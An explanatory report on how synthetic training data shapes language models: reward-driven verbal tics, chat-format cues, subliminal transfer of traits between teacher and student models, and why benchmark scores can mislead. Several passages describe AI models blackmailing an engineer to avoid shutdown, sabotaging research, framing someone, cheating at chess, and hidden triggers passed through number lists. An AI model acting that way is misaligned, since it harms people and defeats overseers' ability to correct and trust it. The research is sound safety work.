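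OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which rewarding answers that contain the tic makes the model produce it more often. Some of those answers then become SFT examples for later training, which makes the model still more likely to produce it. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were justified.

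The evidence for this loop is stronger for the reward than for the reused data. OpenAI directly observed that the reward favored creatures, and that mentions rose during reward training both with and without the Nerdy instructions. For the reused data, it shows only that the examples were present and doesn't estimate how much they added. GPT-5.5 used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, even excluding the Nerdy personality, which is what reused data would produce. But GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI found the faulty reward, so the reward may have contributed again. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to train two copies with the same rewards and remove the creature examples from the SFT data of only one.

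OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans mentioning the creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request.

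People noticed the fault because goblins kept appearing in the model's answers, while no evaluation score had fallen and no training metric had jumped. One "little goblin" in an answer does no harm, so there is no reason to mark it down in a test that grades answers one at a time. The problem is the repetition, which can be seen only by comparing many answers.

### Templates and chat formats as cues

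Templates leave a different kind of artefact. Suppose every fault report in the broadband company's data follows the pattern "My {device} has shown {error} since {day}", and the assistant must fill in a form with the three items. It could learn to recognize devices, errors and days, or it could learn that the device comes after "My" and the day comes last. Both rules give the right answer on every training example, so the training loss doesn't distinguish between them. Only the first rule works when a customer writes "Since Tuesday I keep getting error 651 on the router".

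A model can come to depend on the chat format as a cue, as it can on fixed wording and slot order. Chat models receive each conversation with markers that show where the user's turn and the assistant's turn begin. Every SFT example has the same markers, so they can become a cue for everything else the examples share. Similarly, a friendly opening line brought out the assistant's favorite metaphors in the base models that Fortier and colleagues tested.

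In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five instruction-tuned models the same requests, once in the full chat format and once as bare instructions. Across nine tasks, the bare instructions produced more varied output in 41 of the 45 comparisons. On one set of short stories, the average distance between completions of the same opening ranged across models from 0.18 to 0.39 with the format and from 0.37 to 0.56 without it. When they asked one model for 1,024 random news items, the bare request produced items on sports, health, politics and other subjects, while the formatted request produced mostly science news.

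Two intermediate formats also gave less varied output than the bare instruction. One kept the layout but replaced the markers with meaningless ones, and the other had only the plain words "user" and "assistant". The exact markers therefore matter less than the general look of a chat. Some of the extra variety from the bare instruction may have little value, because a chat model prompted that way can wander off the task.

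Because the experiment changed only the prompt, it shows that the models could still produce the wider range of text. It doesn't establish that synthetic data caused the narrower range, since a chat format would presumably become a cue in the same way if people had written all the answers. Generated data may strengthen the cue, because the text that follows the chat markers is more uniform.

Yun and colleagues also fine-tuned versions of one model on the same data in different formats, then tested each version in several formats. Using the same format in training and testing mattered for the mathematics problems in GSM8K and the checkable instructions in IFEval. It made little difference on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, or on another test of factual knowledge. A company that tests its assistant only with factual questions could therefore miss a mismatch between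 the training format and the one its serving software produces.

### Whether generators pass on their blind spots

A generator may also have a faulty rule of thumb that the student could learn from the generated examples. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) expected this and designed an experiment to show it.

The task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first. Models often predict that it does if all its words appear in the first. This rule usually works, but it fails on pairs such as "The customer called the engineer" and "The engineer called the customer". A model that relies on it does well on MultiNLI, a general collection of human-written sentence pairs, and badly on HANS, a test designed to detect use of the rule.

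Zhang and Pavlick fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on MultiNLI to write new sentence pairs, then used those pairs to train classifiers built on the same base model. The classifiers started with between zero and all 391,722 human-written examples, and each received up to 73,080 synthetic pairs. For comparison, other classifiers received the same number of extra human-written examples instead. If the classifiers inherited the generator's blind spot, their accuracy should have risen on MultiNLI and fallen on HANS.

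That pattern appeared clearly at only one of the six starting points, the one with 20,000 human examples. Accuracy on HANS also fell, though unevenly, for the classifier that had started with all the human examples. Extra human-written data generally helped more on HANS, or harmed less, than generated data did. Zhang and Pavlick conclude that their hypothesis didn't hold overall.

Their counts suggest why. Among pairs where the second sentence followed from the first, 3.9% had complete word overlap in the generated data, compared with 1.6% in the human data. But overlap also became more common among pairs where the second sentence did not follow, so the faulty rule gave the right answer for 92% of the overlapping pairs in the generated data and 90% in the human data. Because the rule was only slightly more accurate on the generated data, the classifiers had little more to gain by relying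 on it.

The researchers also built a deliberately biased set from the generated pairs, in which the second sentence followed from the first whenever their words overlapped and never when they didn't. Accuracy on the HANS pairs where that rule gives the wrong answer dropped toward zero. Synthetic data can therefore pass on a blind spot, but in this experiment it did so only when every example agreed with the faulty rule.

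This result covers one rule in one task, and the generator and student were built on the same fairly old model. The generator had also trained on hundreds of thousands of human-written pairs, which gave it many exceptions to imitate. Template data are more like the biased set, because a template can make a cue agree with the right answer in every example. Generated data are also more like the biased set when the model leaves out a whole kind of case, as GPT-3 did in *Self-Instruct* when it wrote mostly grammatical sentences for a grammar checker.

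### What filters and varied prompts remove

The broadband company could use a keyword filter to find every "I completely understand your frustration" in its dialogues and delete or rewrite the line. It is harder to know which other phrases to filter. When OpenAI searched for mentions of goblins, for example, it also discovered mentions of pigeons. The company could find some of these other phrases by counting the most common openings in its dialogues and comparing them with real agents' openings.

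Changing the seed prompt can remove headings and other layout habits, as it did with Llama. Varying the order and wording of a template's slots helps keep the model from learning a fixed pattern. If the day sometimes comes first, for example, the rule that it comes last no longer fits the data. FLAN's ten templates per dataset likewise make any one phrasing a less reliable cue. Neither change fixes a blind spot unless it produces examples that break the faulty rule, such as sentence pairs with the same words but different meanings.

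Rewriting a generator's text removes some of its deeper habits, but not all. Modarres and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of eight model families had written a text, a task where guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The classifier was right 81% of the time on the original answers and 72% after a language model had paraphrased them in full. When the team also removed formatting, punctuation, capital letters and the words at each end of an answer, accuracy fell to 56%. These figures describe the generators' text, and the team did not train students on the rewritten versions. The rewriting model also has its own habits, and Rawat and colleagues leave open whether a student would resemble that model or the original generator.

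The task matters at least as much. The same kind of classifier was right on 85% to 95% of explanations, advice and creative texts, but on 36% of answers that rewrote a given text and 39% of those that combined several sources. When the prompt supplies most of the content, the generator's habits affect the output less. This is another reason to expect fewer artefacts in data that rework real text than in data a model writes from scratch.

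A developer can also train the habits out afterward. Jang and colleagues took students of one teacher and fine-tuned them on 800 answers from another, in 36 separate runs. After 80 answers, 29 of the students looked more like students of the new teacher, and after 200 answers all of them did. In 18 further runs with 1,000 answers each, the team tried to identify the old teacher after removing the new one from the list of candidates. They succeeded six times, which is what guessing would give. Teacher habits had survived reinforcement learning in the descendants of DeepSeek-R1, but here a modest amount of new SFT text replaced them with another teacher's habits. Human-written answers might avoid introducing a new teacher's habits, if the developer can get a few hundred of them.

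All these remedies depend on a detectable difference in the text, so they offer less protection against subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from seemingly unrelated data.

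## How traits pass through data that say nothing about them

Cloud, Le and colleagues first described subliminal learning in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and *Nature* published their work in April 2026. In their best-known example, a student model came to prefer owls after training only on lists of numbers.

### The owl experiment

The researchers told a model in its system prompt (its standing instructions) that it loves owls. They asked this model, the teacher, to continue short lists of numbers and discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the required format. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the owl instruction, and asked this student about its favorite animal.

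According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release on the published paper, students named their teacher's favorite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favorite. The second group serves as a control because training on thousands of number lists could change a model's answers about animals for reasons unrelated to the teacher's preference.

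The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code. Cloud and colleagues also tested a more serious trait, misalignment, meaning a tendency to give harmful answers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from a misaligned teacher's lists, but the student still gave harmful answers. In another version, the misaligned teacher wrote step-by-step solutions to math problems, and the team kept only correct solutions with no sign of misalignment. Students trained on these solutions still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

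Two findings are evidence against the explanation that the filters missed some reference to the trait. First, the researchers read many examples, asked language models to classify the data, and put examples in a model's prompt to see whether it could infer the trait, but none of these methods reliably detected it. Second, a student built on a different base model didn't reliably acquire the trait, which is hard to explain if the numbers carried an ordinary meaning.

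In another control, the team shuffled the teacher's numbers across all its answers, which kept the numbers but destroyed their order. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) notes that this sharply reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, so the trait didn't depend only on which numbers the teacher used most. In the paper's own experiments on smaller models, artificial lists that matched only how often the teacher used each number kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models but 5% to 36% in OLMo models. The signal therefore seems to take different forms in different models.

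Text with a clear meaning can also carry a trait, even one that contradicts the meaning. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) took teacher models that loved a particular animal, had them paraphrase existing text, and filtered out unfaithful paraphrases. Student models trained on the remaining paraphrases showed an increase of up to 19 percentage points in their preference for the animal, and the preference also rose when the text expressed dislike of the animal.

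### Why imitation can bring a trait along

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that partly explains this transfer. If the teacher and student start from the same parameters, a small enough gradient step toward any teacher output can't move the student away from the teacher. If the output reflects any of the teacher's change from those parameters, the step moves the student closer.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give the core of the argument in symbols. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting parameters. The teacher takes one small step that lowers some loss $L_T$, such as its loss on the sentence "My favorite animal is the owl":

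$$\theta_T=\theta_0+\Delta_T,\qquad \Delta_T=-\varepsilon\,\nabla L_T(\theta_0).$$

The student then learns to match the teacher's outputs on unrelated inputs. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of those outputs with respect to the parameters. The teacher's step changed the outputs by about $J\Delta_T$, so a student that reduces the squared difference with learning rate $\eta$ moves by

$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J^\top J\,\Delta_T.$$

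The overlap between the two movements is

$$\Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

The overlap is a squared length, so it can't be negative for any choice of training data, which affects only $J$. Since $\Delta_T$ points in the direction that lowers the teacher's loss, the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged, to a first approximation.

In a simple example, a model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, which both start at 0. Its score for "owl" is $2a+b$, and its score for a certain number is $a-b$. Training the teacher to like owls moves it to $a=0.2$ and $b=0.1$, which raises its owl score to 0.5 and also raises its number score to 0.1.

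The student trains only on the number score. With a learning rate of 0.5, one step takes it to $a=0.05$ and $b=-0.05$, which gives it the same number score as the teacher, 0.1. Its owl score is $2\times0.05-0.05=0.05$. The student has acquired a tenth of the teacher's preference, although its $b$ moved in the opposite direction from the teacher's.

If the number score were $a-2b$ instead, the teacher's training would have left it at 0, and the student would have learned nothing. Now suppose the student has a different base model, with the same owl score but a number score of $b-a$. To reach the teacher's number score of 0.1, the student moves to $a=-0.05$ and $b=0.05$, and its owl score falls to −0.05. The guarantee depends on the parameters having the same effects on the outputs in both models.

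### Where practice departs from the theorem

The theorem covers one small step of ordinary gradient descent by a student with the same initial parameters as its teacher. Real fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands of steps, usually with an optimizer that rescales each parameter's update. The student also typically learns from sampled tokens, which reflect the teacher's probabilities only on average. In the owl experiment, the teacher's preference came from a prompt, so its parameters never changed.

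*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested whether the one-step argument holds over a full training run. The experiment used a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognize digits. The student started from the same initial parameters as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It then recognized 55% of real digits, compared with 10% expected from guessing.

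During training, 78% of the student's updates pointed slightly toward better digit recognition. The average cosine similarity between the updates and that direction was only 0.0075. When the researchers removed the shared component from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the teacher's extra outputs just as well. A very weak but consistent push toward better digit recognition was therefore enough to teach the skill.

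*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a different account for prompted language models. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers added to a model's internal activations to change its behavior. The team found that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that a student trained on the number lists the teacher then writes learns a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher as it wrote its lists, the students' preference almost disappeared. Removing the learned vector from a student eliminated more than half of its preference.

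This account helps predict which traits will pass. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector directly didn't make the model prefer the animal, and students didn't acquire the preference either. But a single vector can't explain all of the transfer. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on its answers to unrelated requests. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27% to 60%, while the best steering vector they could find brought it only to 49%.

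### When the base models differ

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, number lists from GPT-4.1 nano affected students built on GPT-4.1 nano but not those built on Qwen2.5. Traits passed between different models only in the case of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. Dubiński and colleagues also found no transfer between different models when they trained a Nemotron student on the letter-counting teacher's answers. The student scored 9.5%, compared with 9.8% before training, although it could learn the task well from direct examples.

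Tang and colleagues show that this limit has exceptions. They gave base models animal preferences and trained many students on number lists those models generated. The table shows how many students preferred the animal more strongly than every control student did, and the median rise in the animal's probability among those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
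|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Some transfer occurs in every row, but it is usually much weaker when the models differ. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often required so much training that it damaged the student's general language ability. On-policy distillation, in which the teacher supplies token probabilities for the student's own text, is a bigger concern for developers. It passed a preference for bears between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, partly because the teacher's probabilities include those for animal names even when no animal appears in the text.

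Ordinary text can also carry a preference to a different base model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) discusses experiments in which a teacher model with a favorite country or religion answered everyday requests, and filters removed every reference to the favorite that they could find. Models from other families still acquired the preference when trained on the filtered answers. Later work found faint traces of the preference in the text, which people and language models could often identify, so the filtering seems to have been imperfect.

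There seems to be no published count of how often teachers and students share a base model. In many well-known cases of distillation, they come from different developers. Examples include the original Alpaca, the Qwen and Llama students of DeepSeek-R1, and much of NVIDIA's recent fine-tuning data. But a developer that trains a new version of its model on an earlier version's answers may well use the same base. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* points out that distilling skills learned in reinforcement learning back into the original base model takes much less compute than repeating the reinforcement learning. The broadband company's teacher and student would share a base if the company generated its dialogues with the same open model that it fine-tunes, or trained its next assistant on the current one's answers.

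### Does the effect depend on the training method?

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA's added parameters can change each of the model's matrices in only a limited number of independent directions, called the rank. In their experiments, transfer was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. One student, trained with a prompt beginning "You are ChatGPT", mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers about its favorite animal when tested with that prompt, but in only 1% with Qwen's default prompt. The untrained model mentioned them in 9%.

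Feng and colleagues showed that the result about rank came from using the same learning rate for every rank. When they chose the best learning rate for each, transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks. With 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its parameters trained. With 500,000 different lists, the preference transferred strongly at every rank tested and under full training. Repeating 10,000 lists many times had much less effect at high ranks.

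The team chose the learning rates that produced the strongest preference, so the 87% is a measure of how large the effect can get rather than what a developer should expect. Even so, full fine-tuning doesn't prevent transfer, and a larger dataset makes transfer more likely. Transfer still depends on the prompt, but that offers little protection to a company that trains and deploys its assistant with the same standing instructions.

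### Skills, hidden triggers and variety

Most of these experiments concern favorite animals, which are easy to measure and harmless. Dubiński and colleagues tried more complicated traits. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then trained students on its number lists. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and never on the others. In another test, they used a steering vector to make a teacher cheat at computer chess. Its students tried to cheat in 58% of games after training on numbers, compared with 11% for the original model.

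The students in both tests trained on the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens, which give much more information than the tokens it chose. With sampled tokens alone, the French habit needed 50 times as much data and reached at most 17%. Dubiński and colleagues say they haven't established how much such transfer matters in commercial training.

A teacher model may also pass on how varied its output is through unrelated data. *On the Transfer of Output Diversity via Synthetic Data in Language Models*, a workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, fine-tuned models on generated number sequences, then examined which nouns they produced and how they did on creativity tests. The students partly inherited their teachers' tendencies toward more or less varied output. Stronger fine-tuning could make the output collapse, while lighter training, repeated over several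 generations, preserved and slightly improved variety.

The workshop result complicates the assumption, made in the earlier debate over narrowing, that a student's variety depends on the range of ideas in its training examples and the preferences of its base model. If the result holds more widely, a generator with narrow habits could narrow a student even through data that covers a wide range of ideas. But this is early evidence for a partial effect, and number lists are much more uniform than the data developers normally use.

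### Why reading the data isn't enough

Suppose the broadband company's generator has a hidden tendency to favor one brand of router. The engineers delete every dialogue that mentions the brand, and reviewers find nothing wrong with the rest. A student built on the same base model as the generator could still acquire the tendency. Although inspection can find faults in a dataset, it can't rule out hidden traits.

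Provenance records, which document where data came from, help because the risk depends on facts that don't appear in the text. For each batch of examples, the company should record the exact generator and its base model, any fine-tuning the generator received, the prompts and sampling settings, and the filters applied afterward. If the company later finds a problem with the generator, it can identify every student trained on that generator's output. The records also show whether the generator and student share a base model. If they do, the company could switch to an unrelated generator.

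The company should also record how it trained each student. Feng and colleagues point out that the same data can produce almost no transfer with one training method and strong transfer with another, so a dataset approved for one use shouldn't be automatically approved for others.

Records can't reveal a trait that nobody knows the generator has, so the company also has to test the student's behavior. It is best to compare the student with a control student that learned from a different generator's answers to the same prompts. Both should be tested with the system prompt that customers will get, since Nief and colleagues found that a different prompt can hide the effect. The tests should also include indirect questions, because many of the student models in Feng and colleagues' study named "Qwen" as their favorite animal when asked for a single word, but mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday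 answers.

Related traits are also worth testing for. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) gave teacher models preferences for 30 colors and found that a teacher's preference for one color could strengthen the student's preferences for others, with these effects falling into rough clusters.

Behavioral tests can miss a trait that appears only under conditions the tester doesn't try. In the French experiment, a tester who never used a female name would have found nothing wrong. Examining the student's weights could eventually help. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) developed a method that identified the acquired trait from the weights of nearly every student they trained. Those traits were simple, such as a favorite animal, so the result doesn't yet show that the method could find a hidden trigger.

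### The case that this is a minor problem

A skeptic can accept all these results and still consider subliminal learning a low priority. The researchers usually gave the teacher one strong trait deliberately, then trained the student on a single kind of data. A commercial dataset mixes many tasks and often several generators, whose quirks may partly cancel out. Number lists and similar data also usually transfer little when the teacher and student have different base models. Visible artefacts can spread without any of these conditions. For example, unintended references to goblins from OpenAI's models reached users of a commercial product.

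The range of affected tasks weakens this argument somewhat. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found transfer in all eight new fine-tuning tasks it tested, although its strength varied greatly. In summarization, a preference for whales passed almost completely and one for giraffes didn't pass at all. Commercial datasets are also larger than most used in the experiments, and more unique data strengthened transfer in Feng and colleagues' tests. Nobody has shown whether that holds when the extra data come from many tasks and generators.

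For a company that fine-tunes once on another developer's model, the skeptic is probably right, and checking the data for stock phrases and missing types of customer problem will do more good. The risk is higher for a developer that repeatedly trains models with the same base on each other's output, especially if it uses the teacher's full output probabilities. That developer could measure the effect directly by giving an internal teacher a harmless preference, running its normal filters and training process, and checking whether the student picks up the preference.

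## The case for benchmarks, and what happens when training data resemble the test

Researchers found most of the effects described so far by giving every model the same prompts. A benchmark applies this method to a model that somebody wants to use.

Benchmarks are cheap enough to run on each new version, and others can repeat them. Two models' scores are also comparable if both were tested under the same conditions. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA tested seven models with the same prompt templates, tools, time limits and number of attempts. It averaged the customer-service scores over eight runs, which reduces the risk that luck puts the wrong model ahead.

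A benchmark can also test the model separately from the rest of the system. If the broadband company's assistant gives the wrong refund date, the cause may be the model, an outdated help article or a failed account lookup. A test that puts the correct article and account record in the prompt rules out the last two. If the assistant still gets the date wrong, the company has to change the model or its training data.

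Perhaps the best reason to use a benchmark is to test how an assistant responds to rare dangers. Suppose one customer in 50,000 reports a burning smell from the router. At 5,000 conversations a week, the company would see about one such message every ten weeks, and a bad answer would reach a person in danger. A benchmark can present 300 of these messages in an afternoon. If the assistant handles them all safely, its failure rate on such messages is probably below 1%, because an assistant that failed 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of handling all 300 safely ($0.99^{300}\approx 0.05$).

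### A suite for the effects of synthetic data

An ordinary benchmark marks one answer per question, so it misses narrowing and stock phrases. The broadband company could use a suite with five parts:

| Part | What the model gets | Comparison | Faults it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 500 support questions with agreed answers | The model before fine-tuning | Lost skills, wrong facts |
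| Repeated sampling | 100 open requests, 16 times each | The model before fine-tuning, and several human agents | Narrowing, stock phrases |
| Human-written items | Real customers' questions that played no part in generating the data | Its score on generated questions | Missing kinds of problem |
| Reworded prompts | Each question in five forms, with the details in different orders | Its score on the original wording | Dependence on a template |
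| Stress tests | Rare or dangerous messages | A failure limit set in advance | Unsafe answers |

In the repeated sampling, the human answers show how much similarity is normal. The company should also score the correct answers separately, as Karouzos and colleagues did.

When a test asks each question in five different wordings, a question should count as solved only if the assistant gets all five right. An assistant that answers 90% of all the prompts correctly might fail every wording of 10% of the questions, or one wording of half of them. Under this rule, it would score 90% in the first case and 50% in the second. The second result suggests that the assistant depends on wording.

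Some faults appear only when prompts resemble the training data. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a version of GPT-4o that was fine-tuned on insecure code, which can make a model misaligned more generally, and then on 10,000 examples of good behavior. It gave almost no misaligned answers to eight standard test questions. When the same questions followed a system prompt about coding, it still gave misaligned answers to two of them.

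Aligned training data can cause a similar problem. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), fine-tuning on good answers about physical safety raised one model's rate of misaligned answers on that subject from 6.9% to 18.3%. Broad alignment benchmarks showed no considerable increase. The company therefore needs some test prompts that look like its training dialogues and others that don't, and it needs to score the two groups separately.

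### Testing the dataset before training

The company could look for some of these faults before it pays for a training run. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* compares a generated dataset with a reference dataset that covers what the developer wants. Let $N$ be the average distance from each generated example to the nearest reference example, using embeddings. Let $W$ be the average distance when the generated examples must be matched to the whole reference set, so that no part of it is left out. If $\kappa$ is the average distance between reference examples, then

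$$\text{fidelity}=e^{-N/\kappa},\qquad \text{diversity}=e^{-(W-N)/\kappa}.$$

Suppose half the reference messages are about bills and half about routers, with a distance of 1 between the two subjects and 0 within each. If every generated message is about bills, each has a perfect match in the reference set, so $N=0$ and fidelity is 1. Half of the generated messages would have to move to routers to cover the reference set, so $W=0.5$. Since $\kappa$ is also 0.5, diversity is $e^{-1}\approx0.37$.

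Across the seven sets of generated mathematics problems described earlier, diversity had a correlation of 0.97 with the accuracy of the trained models, while fidelity had no statistically significant correlation. But the researchers built the sets to differ in diversity and kept the generation method the same, so the number of seed problems would presumably have predicted accuracy almost as well.

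Choosing between generators is harder. *RoSE* (Cegin, Pecher and colleagues, 2025) used six generators to make training data for small text classifiers, across 33 combinations of task and language. Simple measures of the text, such as variety of word pairs, identified the best generator in 9% to 21% of cases, about as often as guessing. Always choosing the largest generator picked the best one in 36% of cases. The paper's own method, which trains a classifier on one generator's examples and tests it on examples from the other five, picked the best one in 61%. On average, classifiers trained on data from the generators it chose scored less than one point below those trained on data from the best generator.

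The two studies are compatible. A diversity score can rank versions of a dataset that differ mainly in diversity, but generators also differ in how often they mislabel an example or write poor Welsh. Cegin and colleagues' method also depended on giving each generator ten human examples per label. When the generators weren't given these examples, three simpler measures did better than the method.

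Another approach records how a model learns each example. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, trained classifiers and noted the probability $p_t$ that the classifier gave the correct label at each of $T$ points in training. An example's confidence and variability are

$$c=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t,\qquad v=\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t-c)^2}.$$

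Probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 give a confidence of 0.6 and a variability of 0.24. An example is easy if its confidence is high and its variability is low, hard or mislabeled if both are low, and ambiguous if its variability is high.

Generated examples of sentiment and emotion were mostly easier to learn than human-written ones, and asking the generators for ambiguous examples had no consistent effect. The easy generated examples were also less useful for training than the easy human ones. On a sentiment task with five labels, a classifier trained on the easiest third of the human data reached 56.5% accuracy, close to the 58.1% from the full set. Training on the easiest third of each generated set gave between 17.6% and 38.6%, compared with 20% for guessing. A developer therefore can't assume that a score for selecting good human examples will also work for synthetic ones.

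### "Teaching Claude Why"

The main objection to benchmarks is that developers can generate training data that look like the test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually clear account of what happens when they do. In earlier research, Anthropic had put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas, and some of them blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tried to train this behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4, and measured how often it took the harmful option in three situations: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The model's pre-training had ended before Anthropic published the original scenarios, so it couldn't have read about them.

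The team first trained on data that resembled the test. Claude generated dilemmas with the same structure as the test, in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and a judge model kept the transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. Training on about 10,000 of these transcripts, or 30 million tokens, reduced harmful behavior from 22% to 15%, a small effect for so many examples similar to the test.

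Next, the team changed the reasons given in the responses. The model wrote the new responses with extra instructions in its system prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and to work within established rules. The team removed these instructions before training. The assistant refused to do harm in both datasets but explained its values more often in the new one. The best version reduced harmful behavior to 3%.

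| Training data | Tokens | Harmful behavior |
|---|---|---|
| No added data | none | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, good behavior | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, better reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| Test-like dilemmas, better reasons, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The data in the last row look quite different from the test. In them, a person describes an ethical problem, such as whether to let software take over a decision that needs human approval, and the assistant gives advice. The assistant faces no dilemma itself and takes no action, yet this dataset matched the test-like dataset's results with a twenty-eighth of the tokens.

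This result also depended on the last step of making the advice data, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should think and behave. Without that step, harmful behavior was 19%, so the unusual subject alone wasn't enough to produce the result.

Kutasov and colleagues then ran automated audits that covered a wider range of behavior and did not resemble the training data. Training on test-like dilemmas had lowered the benchmark score but did not reduce misalignment in these audits. The model trained on advice did best on their overall measure of misaligned behavior.

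Anthropic's released models followed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on the test-like dilemmas, reached a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on those dilemmas. The released models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

The advantage of training data that differ from the test may not hold for every model. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also used stories about well-behaved AI systems, and suggests that its 6.9-billion-parameter models may have been too small to generalize from everyday fiction to high-stakes decisions.

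### Why a better score can mean less

A benchmark is useful mainly because its score predicts behavior in situations that aren't on the test. Suppose half of a developer's candidate models behave well in general. Those models pass the benchmark 90% of the time, and the others pass 10% of the time. A model that passes then has a 90% chance of being a good one:

$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.1}=0.90.$$

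Now suppose that training on test-like data raises the bad models' pass rate to 80% without changing how they behave elsewhere. The chance that a passing model is good falls to $0.9/(0.9+0.8)\approx0.53$, so the developer learns almost nothing from a pass. The benchmark still accurately measures behavior on its own items, and failing it is still evidence that a model is bad.

A company can make its training data resemble the test by accident. If its broadband assistant fails ten benchmark questions about refunds, the obvious response is to generate 500 similar dialogues for training. The score will probably rise whether the assistant has learned the refund policy or only how to answer questions of that type.

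This is a stronger argument against training on test-like data than against benchmarks. Kutasov and colleagues used another repeatable test, the audits, to find the problem, and the audits worked because nobody had trained on anything similar. They also consider direct training sensible for a narrow fault, such as one known trick for getting past a model's safeguards, where the test covers nearly everything the developer wants to fix.

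### Test questions in the generated data

Actual test questions can also get into the training data, which is called contamination. A model trained on a benchmark may reproduce its questions when generating data, or a developer may use a public dataset built from those questions.

Developers usually search for contamination with n-grams, runs of $n$ consecutive words or tokens. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a search for 8-grams shared with 208 benchmarks. Matches were most common in the SFT reasoning data, where 0.026% of documents had one. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* reports a rate of at most 0.057% for rephrased web pages, using 10-grams. *CHIMERA* (2026) found almost no overlap between its synthetic questions and two benchmarks, and concludes that leaked questions are unlikely to explain its gains.

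That conclusion is too strong, because n-gram matching can't detect rewording. "My router drops the connection whenever it rains" and "our internet goes off in wet weather" describe the same problem but share no words. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) acknowledges that its own 13-gram check doesn't rule out paraphrased test items. *Beyond Surface-Level Similarity* (2025) distinguishes four levels of contamination: exact copies, paraphrases, closely related problems and shared patterns of reasoning. Generators are good at producing the last three.

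Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of Olmo 3 for duplicates of test items. They counted an example as a duplicate if it would teach a model to solve a particular item, however different the wording. Olmo 3's developers had already filtered the data, but every problem in the programming benchmark MBPP still had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the problems in the harder CodeForces set. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates the researchers found.

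To measure the effect of training on data that resemble the test, researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both the reworded half and the other half. The score on a separate set of detective puzzles barely changed, but it was close to chance.

A second experiment used a more realistic amount of contamination, replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary SFT examples with four reworded versions of each of 125 MuSR test items. In three models, this raised scores on the other 125 items by 10 to 11 points compared with training on clean data. Keeping half of a benchmark out of training is therefore a poor safeguard when its items are all of one type.

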